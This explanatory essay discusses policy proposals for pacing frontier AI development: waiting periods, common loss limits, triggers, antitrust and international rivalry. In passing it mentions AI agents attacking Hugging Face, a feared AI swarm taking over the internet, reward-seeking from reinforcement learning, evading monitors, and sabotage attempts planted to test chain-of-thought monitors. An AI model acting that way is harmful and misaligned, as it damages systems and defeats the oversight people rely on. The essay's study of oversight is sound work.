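Pacing means deliberately limiting the rate of capability growth so that safety work can keep up. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reprints an open letter that more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed in late July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They argued that society might need the option of buying time and that competitive pressure makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

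OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. By 28 July, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff, though these shares are based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording played down the danger, since many experts see a real chance that AI will destroy civilisation.

Amodei went further in September and argued that companies must slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was a fear, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

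Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two of studying current models could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, who can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support.
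3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The steps can overlap, and Anthropic committed to the first immediately. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that the law should leave states free to go further in most areas and should not weaken companies' liability for harm.

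### A speed limit on self-improvement

The speed limit is a waiting period between finishing a new frontier model and using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. More than 100 of its staff are moving to safety work, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

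The running example shows roughly how much such a wait could achieve. Suppose that growth has doubled to 24 points a year because each new model helps build the next, and that each generation still takes three months of work after the wait.

| Waiting period | Growth if research stops during the wait | Growth if research continues at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 points a year | 24 points a year |
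| 14 days | 21 | 22 |
| 60 days | 14 | 19 |
| 90 days | 12 | 18 |

The right-hand column is more realistic because people and older models can keep working. On these figures, Anthropic's 14 days would barely slow growth, but 90 days would undo half of the doubling.

A fixed wait matters more as research gets faster. If AI cut the work on each generation from three months to two weeks, a 14-day wait would double the time per generation. With a 90-day wait, no more than about four generations a year could build on one another, however good AI became at research. Unlike a buffer, the wait applies all the time, so it works even before anyone notices a speed-up.

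The rule would need to define "new model" carefully. Otherwise a developer could keep improving its internal research model through updates that each seemed too small to count as a new model. Comparing each update with the last model that completed a full wait would prevent this.

### Common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, partly as a basis for pacing AI development. Pachocki proposes that developers set common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone. They would then agree on the next limit and milestone. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

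At the rate OpenAI's loss has fallen since February, models would pass through that range in about seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the earlier rate. Developers would therefore have to agree on a limit and its milestone well before any model came close.

Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Developers could easily disagree about whether they had found one. A measurable version might require a monitor to catch all 300 of 300 hidden sabotage attempts planted by outside testers. By the earlier 3/n rule, that would put its miss rate below 1%, at least for attempts like the planted ones.

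Unlike a waiting period, a common limit has no fixed length and ends only when a milestone is reached. This helps if monitoring turns out to be hard, because developers can't just wait for the limit to expire. But a company with a finished training plan and expensive idle computers will want to declare the milestone reached, so somebody else has to judge whether it has been. Pachocki doesn't say who that should be.

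### Steady growth as a target

Most of the tools described so far are based on a forecast of steady growth, whereas the pacing proposals make steady growth a policy goal. If a limit held growth at the forecast 12 points a year, review boards could keep their timetables and developers could keep their change plans.

However, steady growth under a limit is weaker evidence that growth is under control. Suppose developers keep finding better methods that could improve their models by 24 points a year, but a limit holds them to 12. After a year, they know how to gain another 12 points but haven't done so, which people in the field call an overhang. If the limit lapsed, or one company broke it, capability could jump by a year's normal growth almost at once. An overseer who watched only model scores would have seen steady growth until that moment, so embedded evaluators would also need to track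 unused methods.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give overhang as one of their main objections to common limits. Unused methods can also leak or be stolen, which would speed up rivals. But they point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and that the delay still helps unless faster progress later does more harm than the extra time does good. Developers might also lift a limit gradually or never lift it. Larsen and colleagues would still prefer a scheme that also restricted the search for better training methods.

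### If only one measure has a limit

Kaplan supports shared measures for pacing but objects to a limit on loss alone. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports his comparison of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also scored lower on capability (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

He also expects companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, if limits apply only to pretraining. He thinks this would be riskier because reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of what people want. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica mentions that Kaplan is also concerned that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

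Larsen and colleagues agree that the limit is incomplete. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build stronger systems despite the limit. They still favour adopting it if a reasonable third party acts as judge, because companies could add further limits once a first standard existed. That seems right if developers treat the limit as a first step, but the limit could do more harm than good if they used it to argue that no other rule was needed.

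Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A developer would find it much harder to get around limits on all of these. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, prefers to cap companies' computing power or delay the use of new models, because a limit on model capability leaves companies free to keep improving their methods.

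### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei's plan leaves too much to the AI companies. He believes Amodei is sincere but notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public, so its proposals served its interests and it could revise them if they became inconvenient. He thinks bank examiners are effective because the government requires them and can impose large fines. Without that government backing, he expects AI evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron. Evaluators would either need salaries close to those of Anthropic's staff, paid for by people with a stake in the company, or be tempted to take jobs there.

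Amodei had already called on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and in his November outline he asks Congress for binding rules. That answers part of the objection. But until Congress acts, Anthropic sets the length of its own wait, and it has chosen 14 days while recommending that the law require at least 60. A competing company has a reason to choose a shorter wait than it recommends for the law, because a long wait hurts it more if rivals don't wait too. For the same reason, voluntary pacing is likely to stay mild.

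Companies may also break competition law if they agree to slow down together. American courts treat most agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The US government sued carmakers in 1969 for allegedly agreeing to hold back pollution controls. An agreement to slow AI for safety has a better purpose than the one alleged against the carmakers, but it is still an agreement not to compete.

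Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Geoff Penington of OpenAI also raised antitrust problems when he signed the staff letter. Kaplan notes that each developer could adopt the limits in Pachocki's plan individually, which may reduce the legal risk. A statute that set the pace would be much safer legally, because companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with each other.

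### Rivals abroad

A country that slows down alone uses up its lead. If rivals keep growing at their old rate,

time until rivals catch up = lead / (rivals' growth − paced growth)

Suppose American developers in the standing example are 6 points ahead of foreign ones, and everyone has been growing at 24 points a year. If the Americans slow to 12, they lose their lead in six months; if they slow only to 18, they lose it in a year. The lead would run out sooner if spies stole methods that the Americans were holding back. It would last longer if foreign developers depended on copying American ones, because they would slow down too.

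Amodei would pace AI development only as far as the lead allows and protect that lead with export controls on chips. He thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Neither gives a number for how much of the lead pacing would use up, which a legislature would need before setting a limit.

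### How far governments have acted

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its own models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it again, and an independent board committee oversees all three. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards.

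The accord creates no legal duties and sets no limit on the rate of progress. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks treated the accord as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start". The accord could still help with pacing. Sam Altman, quoted by Mowshowitz, suggested that companies discuss limits on loss as part of the standards they promised to develop.

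The United States and China have not announced any way to check how fast each other's AI is advancing, which pacing would require. In September, the White House announced a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei's November essay welcomes. The hotline would help if one country's AI system attacked the other's computers. When Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details. Voice of America reported that an understanding about human involvement in military decisions did not appear in any written statement.

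### Triggers agreed in advance

Governments could agree on a trigger long before they agree that growth is too fast. They would choose a measurement, a level and a response, and the response would follow once the measurement reached that level, unless officials publicly decided otherwise. In the running example, this would remove most of the six months of debate after the alarm.

| Preparation | Months from speed-up to response | Frontier index | Points ahead of plan | Success on the dangerous task |
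|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early trigger, set 3 points above trend | 3 | 106 | 3 | 12% |
| Trigger set 6 points above trend | 6 | 112 | 6 | 50% |
| The same trigger, with a month to put the response in place | 7 | 114 | 7 | 66% |
| No trigger, and six months to agree on a response | 12 | 124 | 12 | 98% |
| No trigger, and two years to write a rule | 30 | 160 | 30 | Over 99.9% |

If the response brings growth back to 12 points a year, the frontier stays as far ahead of plan as it was when the response began. A developer that would have been 12 points ahead of plan after a six-month debate is only 6 points ahead with the trigger. Returning to plan would take a further slowdown, such as a year of growth at 6 points. If the response only tightens safeguards, the frontier keeps getting further ahead of plan, so the safeguards have to keep getting stronger.

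Early triggers set off more false alarms. In the standing example, the 3-point alarm goes off in about half of all normal years. The response should therefore be cheap and easy to reverse at first, and become more severe as the gap grows:

| Gap above the fixed trend | Automatic response | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | More attempts at each dangerous task, and faster reporting of internal scores | The next score below the line |
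| 6 points | A full review of every release, and a longer wait before new models help with research | Several more scores that show growth back on trend |
| 9 points | No larger training runs | A monitoring milestone, confirmed by an outside evaluator |

These levels are only illustrative, but officials should set the real ones while growth is on trend, because once a particular company's model is about to cross one, everyone knows who will lose from it. Officials can keep the power to cancel a response, but they should have to give their reasons in public, which is the best part of Mehta's guided discretion.

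Test scores also reveal a speed-up only after it has produced a stronger model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes earlier signals: the share of AI research done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. A trigger set at 10% would have gone off during those six months. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and if reaching 10% brought restrictions, Anthropic would have a reason to rate Claude's contribution lower.

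Embedded evaluators could check such a signal, though the result may still be uncertain. METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up at about twofold, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, so a trigger at twice the old rate would have been about as likely to be met as not. Much of the redacted evidence that METR saw was also ambiguous. A law could keep the underlying data secret by having evaluators certify only whether a company has crossed the line. To allow for uncertainty, it could set the mildest response near the low end of the range, at perhaps 1.3 times the old rate, and reserve the limits on training for a speed-up that evaluators can clearly distinguish from normal growth.
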